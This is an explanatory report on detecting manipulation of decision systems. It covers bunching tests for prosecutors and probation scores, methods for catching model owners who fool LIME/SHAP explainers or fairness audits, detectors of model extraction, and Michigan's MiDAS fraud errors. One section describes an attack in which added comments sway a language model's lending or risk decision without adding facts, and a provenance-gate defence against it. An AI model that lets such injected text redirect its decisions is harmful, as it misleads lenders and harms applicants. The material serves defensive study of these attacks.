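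The racial gap does not seem to reflect larger drug quantities. Before 2010, the recorded amounts between 60 and 280 grams had nearly the same distribution for white defendants as for Black and Hispanic ones. The gap also persists among people with similar education, age or criminal history, although it is not statistically clear among those with the longest criminal records. About 60% of the gap remains after accounting for differences between court districts.

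Tuttle considers prejudice a likely cause, based on how often people in each state searched Google for a racial slur. In states above the median on this measure, the increase was 3.9 points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.6 for white defendants. In the other states, the figures were 2.0 and 0.9, a difference that could be due to chance. This pattern suggests prejudice, but a state's search history is a very indirect measure of what its federal prosecutors think.

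The same test is harder to run on other drugs because their thresholds are round numbers and have not moved. Tuttle notes that a 2015 working paper from the Bureau of Justice Statistics looked at all drugs and found no racial difference in this use of discretion, but did not account for ordinary bunching at round numbers. An unpublished draft by Cooper (2022) also covers all drug types, but finds that minority defendants are more likely to have amounts at the mandatory minimum.

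### Could the test catch staff who adjust risk scores?

Far less is known about staff who change the inputs to risk tools. Workload is one possible motive, because the scores help determine how much supervision each person needs.

Agencies could look for this with a bunching test. In its 2009 document, Northpointe tells each agency to choose its own cut-offs, and an agency that changes one creates much the same conditions that Tuttle used. Suppose an agency lowers its cut-off for high risk from 8 to 7. Agents who want to spare people stricter supervision would then produce more 6s and fewer 7s. If 9% of people scored 6 before the change and 12% of the next 2,000 do, that is 240 people instead of the expected 180. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 13, so the agency should investigate.

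In an office with 100 assessments, the same rates would mean 12 people instead of 9, which is well within normal variation. The test therefore works for a state or a large county, but not for one agent with a small caseload. It can also give a false alarm if the mix of people being assessed has changed, for example because the courts have started sending fewer serious cases to probation.

Officials who know about the test can weaken it by avoiding numbers just above the threshold. A prosecutor could aim for 320 grams instead of 282, though this would take more evidence. Tuttle's main result held when the range was widened to 280–380 grams, so modest evasion would not have hidden the pattern.

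Evading a risk tool is easier because an agent can change an answer without consequence. An override at least leaves a record that the agent disagreed with the software, and a supervisor can ask why. If an agency makes overrides difficult, some agents may change the answers instead, and the low override rate will then look like agreement with the tool.

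## Auditing a black-box model with conditional anomaly detection

In an audit, the model's owner is the one who may be tampering. An auditor who cannot inspect the model can still submit altered records to learn which fields affect its output, such as sex in a lender's model or race in a recidivism model. An owner who wants to hide the model's use of such a field may return different outputs for the altered records than for real people's records.

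*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) proposes a way to detect this by looking for conditional anomalies, which here are answers that don't fit the answers the same model gave for similar real people.

### How an auditor explains one decision

LIME and SHAP are widely used programs for explaining a single decision. Both alter the person's record many times, submit the altered versions to the model, and fit a simple formula to its outputs.

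Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of her record and looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g)

Here x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the model's output for it and g(x′) is the formula's output. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to her real record, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated formulas. The formula g is a weighted sum of the fields. If the weight on being male is 0.40 and the weight on income is 0.05, the model probably refused her mainly because of her sex.

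SHAP fits a similar formula but takes its weights from game theory. Suppose the model approves 50% of all applicants. Knowing only the woman's income would raise her expected chance of approval to 60%, knowing only her sex would lower it to 30%, and knowing both would lower it to 20%. Her sex lowers the chance by 20 points if it is added first and by 40 if it is added after income, so its contribution is the average, −30. Income raises the chance by 10 points if it is added first and lowers it by 10 if it is added second, so its contribution is zero. The contributions add up to the difference between 50% and 20%. To estimate these chances, SHAP fills in the unknown fields with values from other records, so it also submits records of people who do not exist.

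### Scoring an answer by its neighbours

KNN-CAD, short for k-nearest-neighbours conditional anomaly detector, needs only the model's final answer, such as "approve" or "refuse". The auditor first collects real records and gets the model's answer to each. For any further record, the auditor finds the most similar real ones and splits them into those with the same answer as the new record and those with the other answer. If d_own is the distance to the first group and d_other the distance to the second, then:

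score = d_other / (d_own + d_other)

Suppose a recidivism model rates an altered record as low risk. Similar people whom it also rated low risk are at a distance of 4 from the record, and those it rated high risk are at a distance of 1. The score is 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.2, which is suspicious because the model usually rates people like this as high risk.

| Neighbours of the new record | d_own | d_other | Score |
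|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the other answer are closer | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Both groups are equally close | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Those with the same answer are closer | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| All have the same answer | 2 | None, counted as infinite | 1 |
| All have the other answer | None, counted as infinite | 2 | 0 |

In the published tests, Carmichael and Scheirer used the 15 nearest records and took the largest distance in each group. When both answers occur among the neighbours, the largest distances are often similar. Distances of 3.0 and 2.6, for example, give a score of 0.46. Very high and very low scores therefore occur mostly when all the neighbours got the same answer.

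KNN-CAD compares a model's outputs only with other outputs from the same model. A model that openly rejects every woman can score well because its outputs are consistent. The method tests for concealment, so the auditor still needs LIME or SHAP to find the discrimination.

A low score can also have an innocent cause. A lender that refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 0.40 will refuse an applicant at 0.41, even if it approved the applicant's closest neighbours at 0.39. One odd decision is weak evidence, so the auditor has to look at many of them together.

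### From odd answers to a verdict

CAD-Detect does this by comparing two sets of scores. The auditor keeps 90% of the real records as possible neighbours and sets the other 10% aside. KNN-CAD then scores those records and altered versions of them. If the model treats real and altered records alike, the two sets of scores should look similar.

To compare them, CAD-Detect draws a cumulative curve for each set, showing what share of the scores falls at or below each value from 0 to 1. Low scores make the curve rise early, which increases the area under it. The difference between the two areas is:

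Δ = area for altered records − area for real records

For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the curve is one minus the average score, so Δ is roughly the average score of the real records minus the average score of the altered ones. If the real records average 0.90 and the altered ones 0.60, Δ is about 0.30. CAD-Detect flags the model if Δ reaches a threshold.

CAD-Defend tries to repair the explanation. It scores each altered copy that LIME or SHAP generates, discards those with low scores and generates replacements until there are enough. The explainer then uses only the copies that pass. The published threshold is 0.75, which mostly keeps copies whose neighbours all got the same answer. If nearly every copy fails, the process can repeat many times, so the auditor may have to limit the number of rounds or lower the threshold.

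This filter could discard true answers. Changing only a person's sex barely moves a record that has hundreds of other fields, so most of its neighbours will still be of the original sex. If the model openly discriminates, its answer for the changed record will differ from its answers for those neighbours, and CAD-Defend may discard the evidence the auditor wants. The tests showed little sign of this, as the filter hardly changed the explanations of models that concealed nothing.

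### Results on three data sets

Carmichael and Scheirer used ProPublica's COMPAS records from Florida, the German Credit dataset of borrowers' records, and Communities and Crime, which combines US census, police and crime data about places rather than people. The models were simple rules written for the experiment, not the real COMPAS or a bank's model. One rated every African American defendant as high risk, another labeled every male borrower a good customer, and the third predicted less violent crime wherever the white share of the population was above average.

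The table gives Δ both when the model applied the same rule to altered records and when it concealed the rule from the auditor. Where there are two values, the researchers tried two versions of the concealment.

| Data set | LIME, nothing concealed | LIME, rule concealed | SHAP, nothing concealed | SHAP, rule concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
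| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

With SHAP, CAD-Detect caught every staged attack and raised no false alarms at any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12. With LIME, it did so only at thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12.

That window is too narrow to rely on. The researchers could find it because they knew which models were concealing something, but a real auditor has to choose the threshold without knowing that. At 0.10, the auditor would wrongly flag the COMPAS model that concealed nothing, and at 0.13 they would miss both attacks on Communities and Crime.

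LIME and SHAP alter records partly at random, so Δ also changes from run to run. In ten repeated trials, the two LIME results nearest the threshold each had a standard deviation of about 0.01, as large as the whole window. If the results follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.115 would wrongly flag the COMPAS model in roughly three runs out of ten and miss each Communities and Crime attack about as often. With SHAP, a threshold of 0.06 is about six standard deviations from the nearest result on either side.

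LIME does worse because its altered records are less realistic. Even a model that isn't built to fool an audit produces outputs for these records that don't match those for their nearest real neighbours, which raises Δ.

The gap with LIME is 0.19 on COMPAS, 0.11 on German Credit and only 0.03 on Communities and Crime, so a separate threshold for each data set would help. An auditor could estimate a baseline by training a model on the same records and calculating its Δ. But a lender's model may be much more complicated than the auditor's, and its Δ could differ from that baseline even if the lender is hiding nothing.

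The evidence is also limited, since the tests included only six cases in which the model concealed nothing, three for each explainer. Zero false alarms in six independent cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 40%.

CAD-Defend mostly worked. The researchers scored how well each explanation agreed with the fields the model used. These scores are useful mainly for comparisons within a data set. For COMPAS with LIME, agreement was 0.31 without concealment, fell to 0.10 under one of the attacks and returned to 0.31 with CAD-Defend. For German Credit with SHAP, the corresponding scores were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.27. In one of the Communities and Crime tests with LIME, CAD-Defend moved the racial field into second place more often but did not restore it to first.

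### Real records, queries and occasional cheating

Carmichael and Scheirer warn that realistic records can be expensive or hard to collect. This is probably a bigger obstacle in lending than in criminal justice, where the COMPAS data is already public. The auditor may not need many records, since KNN-CAD performed almost as well with only 10% of the COMPAS data.

The number of queries needed can also limit an audit. In the tests, LIME used 5,000 altered copies for each person, so explaining 100 decisions would take half a million queries. CAD-Detect gave steady results with about 1,000 altered records, so detecting that an owner is concealing something takes far fewer queries than finding out what is being concealed.

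The researchers did not test an owner who cheats only occasionally. Because Δ compares averages, a few false answers have little effect on it. If the model that concealed its rule in the COMPAS test with SHAP had done so for only one altered record in ten, Δ would have been about 0.00 instead of 0.20. But the owner would also have hidden less, because the other nine answers would still reveal the role of race. Occasional cheating is more worrying if the owner saves it for a few sensitive cases.

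An explanation can pass CAD-Detect and still be incorrect. Other researchers have found LIME and SHAP explanations to be inconsistent or unfaithful to the model even when nobody is trying to manipulate the explanations.

### When the lender's alarm catches the auditor

Lenders have a legitimate reason to watch for unusual queries, because a competitor can train a copy of the model by submitting enough records and noting the answers. This might take ten thousand queries or more, according to *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017). At the settings used in the COMPAS test, an auditor using LIME would reach ten thousand queries after explaining two decisions.

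Miller and colleagues point out that randomly generated queries are easy to detect because they are extreme outliers. An auditor's altered records are not completely random, but many are unusual enough that they would probably stand out too.

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) describes other systems that analyze sequences of queries. These systems store what users have submitted, on the assumption that an attacker's queries are either unusually similar to each other or unlike normal ones. One system measures the average distance from each new query to the nearest earlier ones and cancels the user's account if that distance is too small. An auditor who submits 5,000 versions of the same applicant would likely trigger this defense.

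*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector for catching model copying. It checks whether the distances between a user's queries follow a normal distribution, as they are supposed to in honest use. According to *D-ADD* (2025), the detector works well when the queries mix real examples with artificial variations on them, but it misses more general kinds of copying. LIME's queries are artificial variations on real examples, so a lender using PRADA might flag an auditor who uses LIME but miss a competitor who is copying the model.

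Newer detectors can have low false-alarm rates. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests one that applies a standard measure of the difference between two collections of data to language model queries. In one set of results, it flagged 0.7% of benign traffic and detected 93.1% of attacks on average across five settings. It caught 65.3% of attacks in the hardest setting and every attack in the other four. Four competing detectors flagged 4.7% to 11.3% of benign traffic and caught fewer attacks on average.

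However, those rates may not apply to auditors. A false-alarm rate depends on which queries the designers count as benign, and *PRADA* acknowledges that its accuracy depends on describing benign use correctly. If the benign examples include no audits, a detector with a 0.7% false-alarm rate could still flag every auditor. The rates could also be quite different in lending, where the queries are loan applications rather than text.

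A false alarm could wrongly implicate a lender as well as delay the audit. Rashid and Such mention a proposed defence that deliberately gives inconsistent answers to queries it considers abnormal. If a lender used this defence to prevent copying of its model, CAD-Detect might well flag the lender. The flag would be correct in that altered records were getting different treatment, but the lender might have had no intention of deceiving a regulator. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that the motive could be protecting privacy or preventing copying. Whatever the motive, the auditor has not received the model's real answers.

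The lender could exempt the auditor's account from monitoring, but it would then know exactly which queries belong to the audit. Carmichael and Scheirer recommend that auditors limit the rate of their queries to avoid suspicion. This slows the audit and requires a legitimate auditor to act like an adaptive attacker.

### Hiding the part of the audit that counts

Owners have already used their knowledge of an auditor's questions to influence the results. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements it found, which made the library look cleaner than the service was.

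Recent research on audits is mostly about whether the model approves two groups at different rates, which is a simpler question than which fields matter. If it approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The model's owner can hide a gap by changing a few of the model's answers during the audit.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes checking the model owner's answers against records whose correct answers the auditor already knows. Too many errors suggest manipulation. The paper proves that an owner who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor must keep these records private.

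Even private records gave limited protection. In simulated audits of models that predicted employment from census data or recognised features in photographs of celebrities, an owner could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Increasing the audit to 5,000 queries nearly eliminated the problem for one easy task, recognising a smile, but an owner could still hide some of the gap on harder tasks, including predicting employment.

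Tampering is harder to detect on hard tasks, because the auditor has to allow for the mistakes an unaltered model makes. In lending, the Luxembourg bank's overdraft model was wrong about one request in five. If an owner changed 1% of such a model's answers, the error rate would rise to at most 21%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The auditor would also have few correct answers to compare with the model's for refused applicants, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

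Godinot and colleagues check for manipulation by planting records for which they already know the model's normal answer, for example because they submitted the same record through the public service. For a lender, these could come from past applicants willing to share their decisions. If the owner changes m of n answers, the auditor plants k records, and each has a chance q of going unrecognised, then:

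chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, the owner needs to change only two answers to hide one percentage point of the gap. With five planted records and q = 0.8, the chance of detection is about 2%.

The researchers hide from the owner which records the auditor checks. The owner and the auditor agree on a larger set, such as 2,000 people, and the owner commits to an answer for each. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the owner from learning which ones. The auditor learns nothing about the other 1,600 answers, so the audit reveals no more about the model than an ordinary audit would.

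The larger set improves detection because the owner is uncertain about the sample. Size alone doesn't help, since changing ten answers out of 2,000 is the same proportion as two out of 400. With only ten changes, the owner would be right at the limit on average, and an unlucky sample would fail the audit. To be 95% sure of passing, the owner would need a safety margin of roughly seven points, assuming the model approves about half of each group. That means changing about 80 answers, which raises the chance of detection to about 15%.

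The paper's theorem uses a much larger margin, about 21 points in this example. The proof shows that this margin is enough for the owner to pass reliably, but not that the owner needs it. The advantage over an ordinary audit is therefore probably smaller than the theorem implies, especially against an owner willing to risk failing.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to COMPAS and to data on 30,000 credit-card customers, assuming an owner trying to hide half of the gap. The new method often roughly doubled the calculated chance of detection. Detection was most likely for race in COMPAS, where the original gap was 16.4 points, compared with 2.8 points between men and women in the credit-card data. To hide half of either gap in an ordinary audit, the owner would have to change just under 40 answers, but that is nearly 3% of the 1,389 answers in the COMPAS audit and only about 0.6%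 of the 6,750 in the credit-card audit. By the researchers' formula, 50 planted records that the owner could not recognise would expose the manipulation in an ordinary audit about 76% of the time for race in COMPAS, but only about 25% of the time for sex in the credit-card data.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) puts more emphasis on preventing the model from being copied. The owner prepares a pool of records that should be informative about fairness without revealing much else about the model, and the auditor chooses queries from it. A lender would have less reason to block such an audit, but it would control which queries the auditor can make, even though it is the party under suspicion. Godinot and colleagues' version is safer in this respect, because either side can propose the set and the other can request additions or deletions.

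All these methods assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that this may be false when several parties pool their results. One standard protection is to discard reports far from the majority, but this becomes less reliable when the parties hold different kinds of data. If a lender treated women badly in only one region, the auditor there could submit an accurate report and have it discarded as an anomaly.

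## Models that read written evidence and the check on who wrote it

Besides numbers, loan and probation files contain prose, such as an explanation of a missed payment, a letter from an employer or an officer's notes on an interview. Language models can read this prose, so someone who wants a different decision can try to influence the model's output through the text instead of altering a figure. The rule checks and statistical detectors described so far would not detect this, because every field in the record stays the same.

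### A case in words, an answer in numbers

A typed decision model reads a written case and returns only an option, a score or a probability. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, explain that the calling software supplies the case and one or more questions, each with a fixed list of possible answers. The model gives each answer a probability. TypeSafe AI released a commercial model of this kind, Jev, on 15 September 2026.

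A lender might ask a model whether an applicant is likely to have difficulty repaying. If the model returns 0.62, the lender's software treats that as a yes because it is above 0.5. The lender could also ask the model to choose between "approve", "refuse" and "refer", or to rate the risk from 0 to 4. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) points out that the model's answer is the decision unless the surrounding software adds a review.

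### What lenders and probation services are known to use

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JevRisk*, tested how well Jev could judge the risk of lending to a borrower. Ordinary code calculated warning signs, such as an instalment paid five or more days late, and Jev read these along with the applicant's profile and a summary of their credit history. Jev rated a defaulter as riskier than a good payer 65.1% of the time on Lending Club loans and 62.8% of the time on loans from Home Credit, another consumer lender. The best conventional models needed roughly 1,000 to 3,000 past loans with known outcomes to do as well. Scoring all 546,018 Lending Club loans would cost about $31. But the test used old data, and the researchers leave the decision to refuse a loan to an analyst.

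Tang and Zheng's review of 28 early papers lists no uses in lending or criminal justice decisions. *Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026) sorts 2,170 public projects that use Jev into 18 categories, none specific to either field. It leaves out private and commercial software, where a bank's system would normally be.

There is better evidence of language models preparing material for people who then decide. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks, runs supervised trials of generative AI. One use HKMA (2024) suggested was judging creditworthiness from financial statements and other unstructured data about borrowers. The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks* reports that over 70% of the AI-generated credit assessments were considered valuable for reference. That is a fairly low standard, and it doesn't measure how the systems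 would handle a misleading document.

The UK Ministry of Justice's *nDelius Contact Log Semantic Search* describes a tool for searching the notes that probation staff keep on each person. A language model reads every entry and picks out those closest in meaning to the search. Staff made about 5,000 searches per weekday in March 2025, some of them to inform risk assessments. Another tool summarised more than 1.5 million probation meetings between October 2025 and September 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. A tool being piloted in the courts drafts interview notes, which are one of several inputs to pre-sentence reports. People still make the decisions, but they may be working from text that a model has selected or condensed.

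### Comments that added no facts

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) tests whether outsiders can change a typed decision model's correct answer without adding any facts. The restriction matters because new facts can change which decision is correct. If a letter shows that an applicant has had a pay rise, for example, approving her may be right. If the facts and the question stay the same, so does the correct answer, and a model that switches to a different one has made a mistake.

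The researchers used 300 items from three public benchmarks: yes-or-no reading questions, long stories that call for some deduction, and reviews to rate from 0 to 4. None involved a credit or recidivism decision. The attacker could add up to ten short comments, each labelled as external, and query the model up to 100 times per item.

The comments changed 75 of the 216 correct Jev decisions that the researchers attacked, or 34.7%. On five other models, they changed between 47% and 67%. Asking Jev the same question again without comments changed only 1.4% of its answers, so random variation explains very little of the effect. A separate model checked the 75 successes for added facts and other breaches of the rules. It passed 65, and counting only those would reduce the rate to 30.1%. Two people also reviewed 30 of the successes and did not agree that any of them contained a new fact.

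Comments changed 65.7% of Jev's correct answers about the stories, compared with 22.0% for the yes-or-no questions and 19.0% for the reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest that comments have the most influence when the question leaves a lot open to interpretation, as does the question of whether someone will have difficulty repaying. Ordinary code can answer a question with a definite answer, such as whether their debt ratio is below 0.40, without a language model. The size of the effect on real loan files is unknown.

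A lender would notice 100 queries from one borrower, but TypeSafe provides the same model to every customer, according to *When the Top Answer Decides*. A broker who knew roughly what the lender asked the model could therefore test drafts of a letter from their own TypeSafe account, and the lender's query monitoring would not detect it.

### Asking again without the letter

Wang and colleagues' defence, the Provenance Gate, does not try to judge whether a comment is manipulative. It uses the text's source as the test of normality, so only text from an approved source can change the decision. For a lender, it would work like this:

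1. The lender's software labels each piece of text by source. The original file and any updates from approved sources, such as a credit bureau, are authorised, and all other text is unauthorised.
2. The model answers the question with all the text included.
3. The software removes the unauthorised text and asks the model again.
4. The gate keeps the answer that the model gave without the unauthorised text. If the full text had produced a different decision, the gate holds that change and reports it.

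A case can go to a human reviewer because the model's answer without the unauthorised text falls exactly on the boundary between two decisions, or because an approved update seems to have changed the lender's rule and not just the facts. The repeat query includes an extra question to check for a rule change.

Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose probability of difficulty repaying is above 0.5. The figures here are invented:

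| Text the model reads | Probability of difficulty | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loan file | 0.62 | Refuse |
| Loan file and broker's letter | 0.44 | Approve |
| Loan file and bureau's correction | 0.38 | Approve |
| Loan file, bureau's correction and ex-partner's letter | 0.57 | Refuse |

If a broker's letter arguing for approval is the only addition to the file, the gate removes the letter and keeps the refusal. The lender needs no extra query because it already has the model's answer for the file alone.

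Now suppose that the bureau sends a correction because one of the missed payments belonged to someone with the same name. On the same day, a letter arrives from the applicant's former business partner, who wants the lender to refuse her. With both documents, the model still refuses her, so a lender that looked only for changed decisions would notice nothing. The gate removes the partner's letter, queries the model again and approves her. It never needs more than this one extra query.

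An adaptive attacker gains nothing by rewording the letter, because the gate's final decision comes from queries that do not include it. This guarantee requires correct labels and a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Jev nearly meets the second condition; in one study that Tang and Zheng cite, 4 of 510 answers changed when the same input was repeated. The gate also does not correct the model's own mistakes, so if the model wrongly refused the applicant on her original file, the gate keeps that refusal.

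### Honest updates and honest letters

When the researchers replayed the attacks that had succeeded, the gate blocked all 75 on Jev and all 225 on the other five models. This result was almost certain because the gate discards the attacker's text.

A more useful test is whether legitimate updates still get through. Wang and colleagues wrote 18 records, each with one authorised change of fact. With Jev, the gate held none of these changes. With the smallest model, it wrongly held or escalated 45.5% of them because the model misclassified new facts as new rules. Eighteen records are too few to be conclusive, and even Jev's result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 15%.

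The gate also blocks accurate information from outsiders. If a landlord writes that a missed rent payment was the bank's fault, the letter cannot change the decision unless a loan officer checks the claim with the bank and adds the correction as an authorised entry. This creates work for staff, and an honest applicant depends on somebody doing it. A held change is not evidence against the applicant, since she may not know that anyone wrote.

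### Filters that judge the text

Wang and colleagues compared the gate with several defences that leave the comments in place or judge their content. They also reran the attack against most of these defences so that it could adapt to them:

| Defence | Blocked, of 75 replayed attacks | Fall in successes when the attack adapted | Effect on honest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the model about the comments, marking them or repeating the task | 31–43 | 24–38% | Little change in accuracy when there were no comments |
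| Sending uncertain answers to a person | 48 | 38% | Reviewed 26% of correct decisions that had no comments |
| Discarding comments that seem to reinterpret the rule | 49 | 62% | Not measured for helpful comments |
| Provenance Gate | 75 | Not tested, because the comments cannot affect its decision | Ignores helpful comments from unauthorised sources |

Sending uncertain answers to a person would take a lot of staff time. Staff would review about 260 of every 1,000 honest files that the model would have decided correctly, and about a third of the replayed attacks still got through. In tests of seven decision models, *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also found that a confidence threshold does not reliably screen out manipulated text.

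There is very little evidence on how often text filters flag honest writing. The researchers tested one filter, a language model that looks for added facts and other breaches of the rules, on 30 labelled comments. It caught all 20 that broke the rules but also rejected three of the ten that did not. The observed false-alarm rate is therefore 30%, but with only ten comments the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The filter is also unsuited to the attack in this study, which uses comments that add no facts, because it is designed to let such comments through.

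The filter that discards attempts to reinterpret the rule left the model's accuracy unchanged on files without comments, but that result does not show how many honest letters it would discard. An applicant who explains why a missed payment should not count against her is asking the lender to see the facts differently, as an attacker does. Wang and colleagues argue that no filter can tell an honest letter from an attack based on its content.

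### When the applicant is the source

The Provenance Gate works best when the suspicious text is optional, like the broker's letter. But according to Birur and colleagues, people routinely write the evidence used in decisions about them. A loan application includes the applicant's own account of their job, income and reasons for borrowing. The gate accepts this account, including any false statements, if the lender labels it as authorised, but removes much of the application if the lender labels it as unauthorised.

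An example from Yang and colleagues shows how much one statement can change a risk score. Their score multiplies two of Jev's answers, the probability that the applicant will have difficulty repaying and the probability that the occupation is a risky one. A labourer who had paid 5 of 19 instalments late scored 0.52 × 0.36 = 0.187. A police employee with a better record scored 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010. If the labourer had claimed the police job and only the occupation answer had changed, the score would have been 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.026, about a seventh of the original. Leaving out the occupation would stop that lie from affecting the score, but honest police employees would lose the benefit of a steady job.

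A better solution is to confirm the job with the employer and treat the employer's reply as the authorised entry. Some claims, such as how the applicant intends to use the money, have no outside source to confirm them. For these, the lender could still run the model with and without the statement and have an employee review cases where the decision changes. However, this would probably flag people with thin files most often, because their own statements make up more of the evidence.

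In criminal justice, it would make little sense to interview a defendant about his drug use or his plans and then remove his answers. The source of a claim can also become unclear as text passes through the system. A man on probation might tell his officer that he has stopped drinking. Software summarises the meeting, the officer approves the summary, and the claim enters the official record. A gate that accepts everything in the officer's notes would treat the man's sobriety as an authorised fact, although nobody has checked it. To prevent this, the software would have to label the claim as the man's when he makes it and keep that label in every later summary.

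## False alarms and Michigan's unemployment fraud system

An employee who opens a flagged file needs to know how likely it is that someone manipulated the record. That likelihood is the detector's precision, and it depends on the base rate of manipulation as well as the detector's quality. If few people cheat, most flags can be false alarms even if the detector rarely flags honest people. Between 2013 and 2015, a system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and the state later reversed most of the findings it reviewed.

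### How the base rate changes precision

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, of which 500 are manipulated. Its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so it flags 450 manipulated applications and 1,990 of the 99,500 honest ones. Precision is 450 out of 2,440, or 18%, which means more than four in five flagged applicants are honest.

If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then:

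precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes the other two numbers:

| Manipulated, of 100,000 | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 45 | 1,999 | 2% |
| 500 | 2% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 450 | About 100 | 82% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% greatly improves precision, but the last row is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally misses more manipulation. If the detection rate fell to 50%, precision would still be about 72%, but half of the manipulated applications would get through.

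A lender rarely knows its base rate. It can estimate precision directly, though, by thoroughly investigating a random sample of flagged applications.

The 2% false-alarm rate is also an average. Suppose one in ten honest applicants belongs to a group that the detector wrongly flags 6% of the time. Its 9,950 honest members then account for 597 of the 1,990 false alarms, or 30%, while the false-alarm rate for everyone else is about 1.6%. If members cheat as often as everyone else and the detector catches them equally well, a flag is much weaker evidence against a member, because it is correct 7% of the time, compared with 23% for everyone else.

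### What MiDAS treated as fraud

Michigan's system checked claims for unemployment benefits, not loans or risk scores. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It was meant to search for discrepancies in benefit recipients' records, according to a 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants.

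Wages were one source of discrepancies. Employers reported them by the quarter, but benefits depended on whether a person had earned anything in the weeks they claimed for. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Spread evenly over 13 weeks, her wages come to $600 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. The employer was a trusted source and reported the correct total, but the total did not show when she had earned the money. The court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* mentions an "income spreading practice", which was presumably this kind of averaging.

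Claimants received a questionnaire, and MiDAS used logic trees (fixed sequences of if-then rules) to help decide whether they had committed fraud. Failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

The district court found that the forms gave people inadequate notice that the agency suspected them of fraud, but it did not decide how this had affected individual plaintiffs. An earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes someone who first learned of a fraud finding when the agency imposed a $29,000 penalty. Another claimant, Michelle Davison, found out when she received a letter notifying her that the Internal Revenue Service had seized her tax refunds.

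A fraud finding immediately ended a person's benefits and brought a fourfold penalty, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which summarises an earlier appeal in the case. The agency could then collect the debt from wages and tax refunds. The plaintiffs blamed false findings for an eviction and bankruptcies.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against using logic trees for fraud findings and that his advice "went unheeded". The director ended the automatic decisions around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. That September, the US Department of Labor wrote to her that a fraud finding required a complete investigation and a chance to respond, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". The state agency replied that it could find no such limit in the regulations.

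### How many findings were wrong

The state then reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for penalties that nobody had appealed:

| Who decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed, roughly |
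|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals. There were more cases than people because some people had more than one.

The court's opinion cites the plaintiffs' allegation of a higher error rate, 93%, but doesn't give the number of cases behind it. The 85% rate is better supported, but it applies only to decisions that the computer made alone. Rates also differ between stages of the review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year. By then, the agency may have been reviewing mainly cases that investigators had handled.

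If the review was right, the precision of the fraud findings made by the computer alone was about 15%, or nearly six wrong findings for every correct one. That is slightly worse than the 18% in the invented lending example. These figures are not enough to calculate the false-alarm rate or the detection rate, because they leave out the claims that MiDAS did not flag.

For cases that an investigator had also handled, precision was 56%, meaning that the review did not uphold 44% of the findings. Investigators may well have prevented some mistakes, but the comparison is uncertain because the agency presumably did not refer cases to them at random.

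The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. The review is hard to reconcile with testimony from the director of the agency's modernisation office, who said that he and Geskey had investigated an alleged tendency to treat every overpayment as fraud and had not found it.

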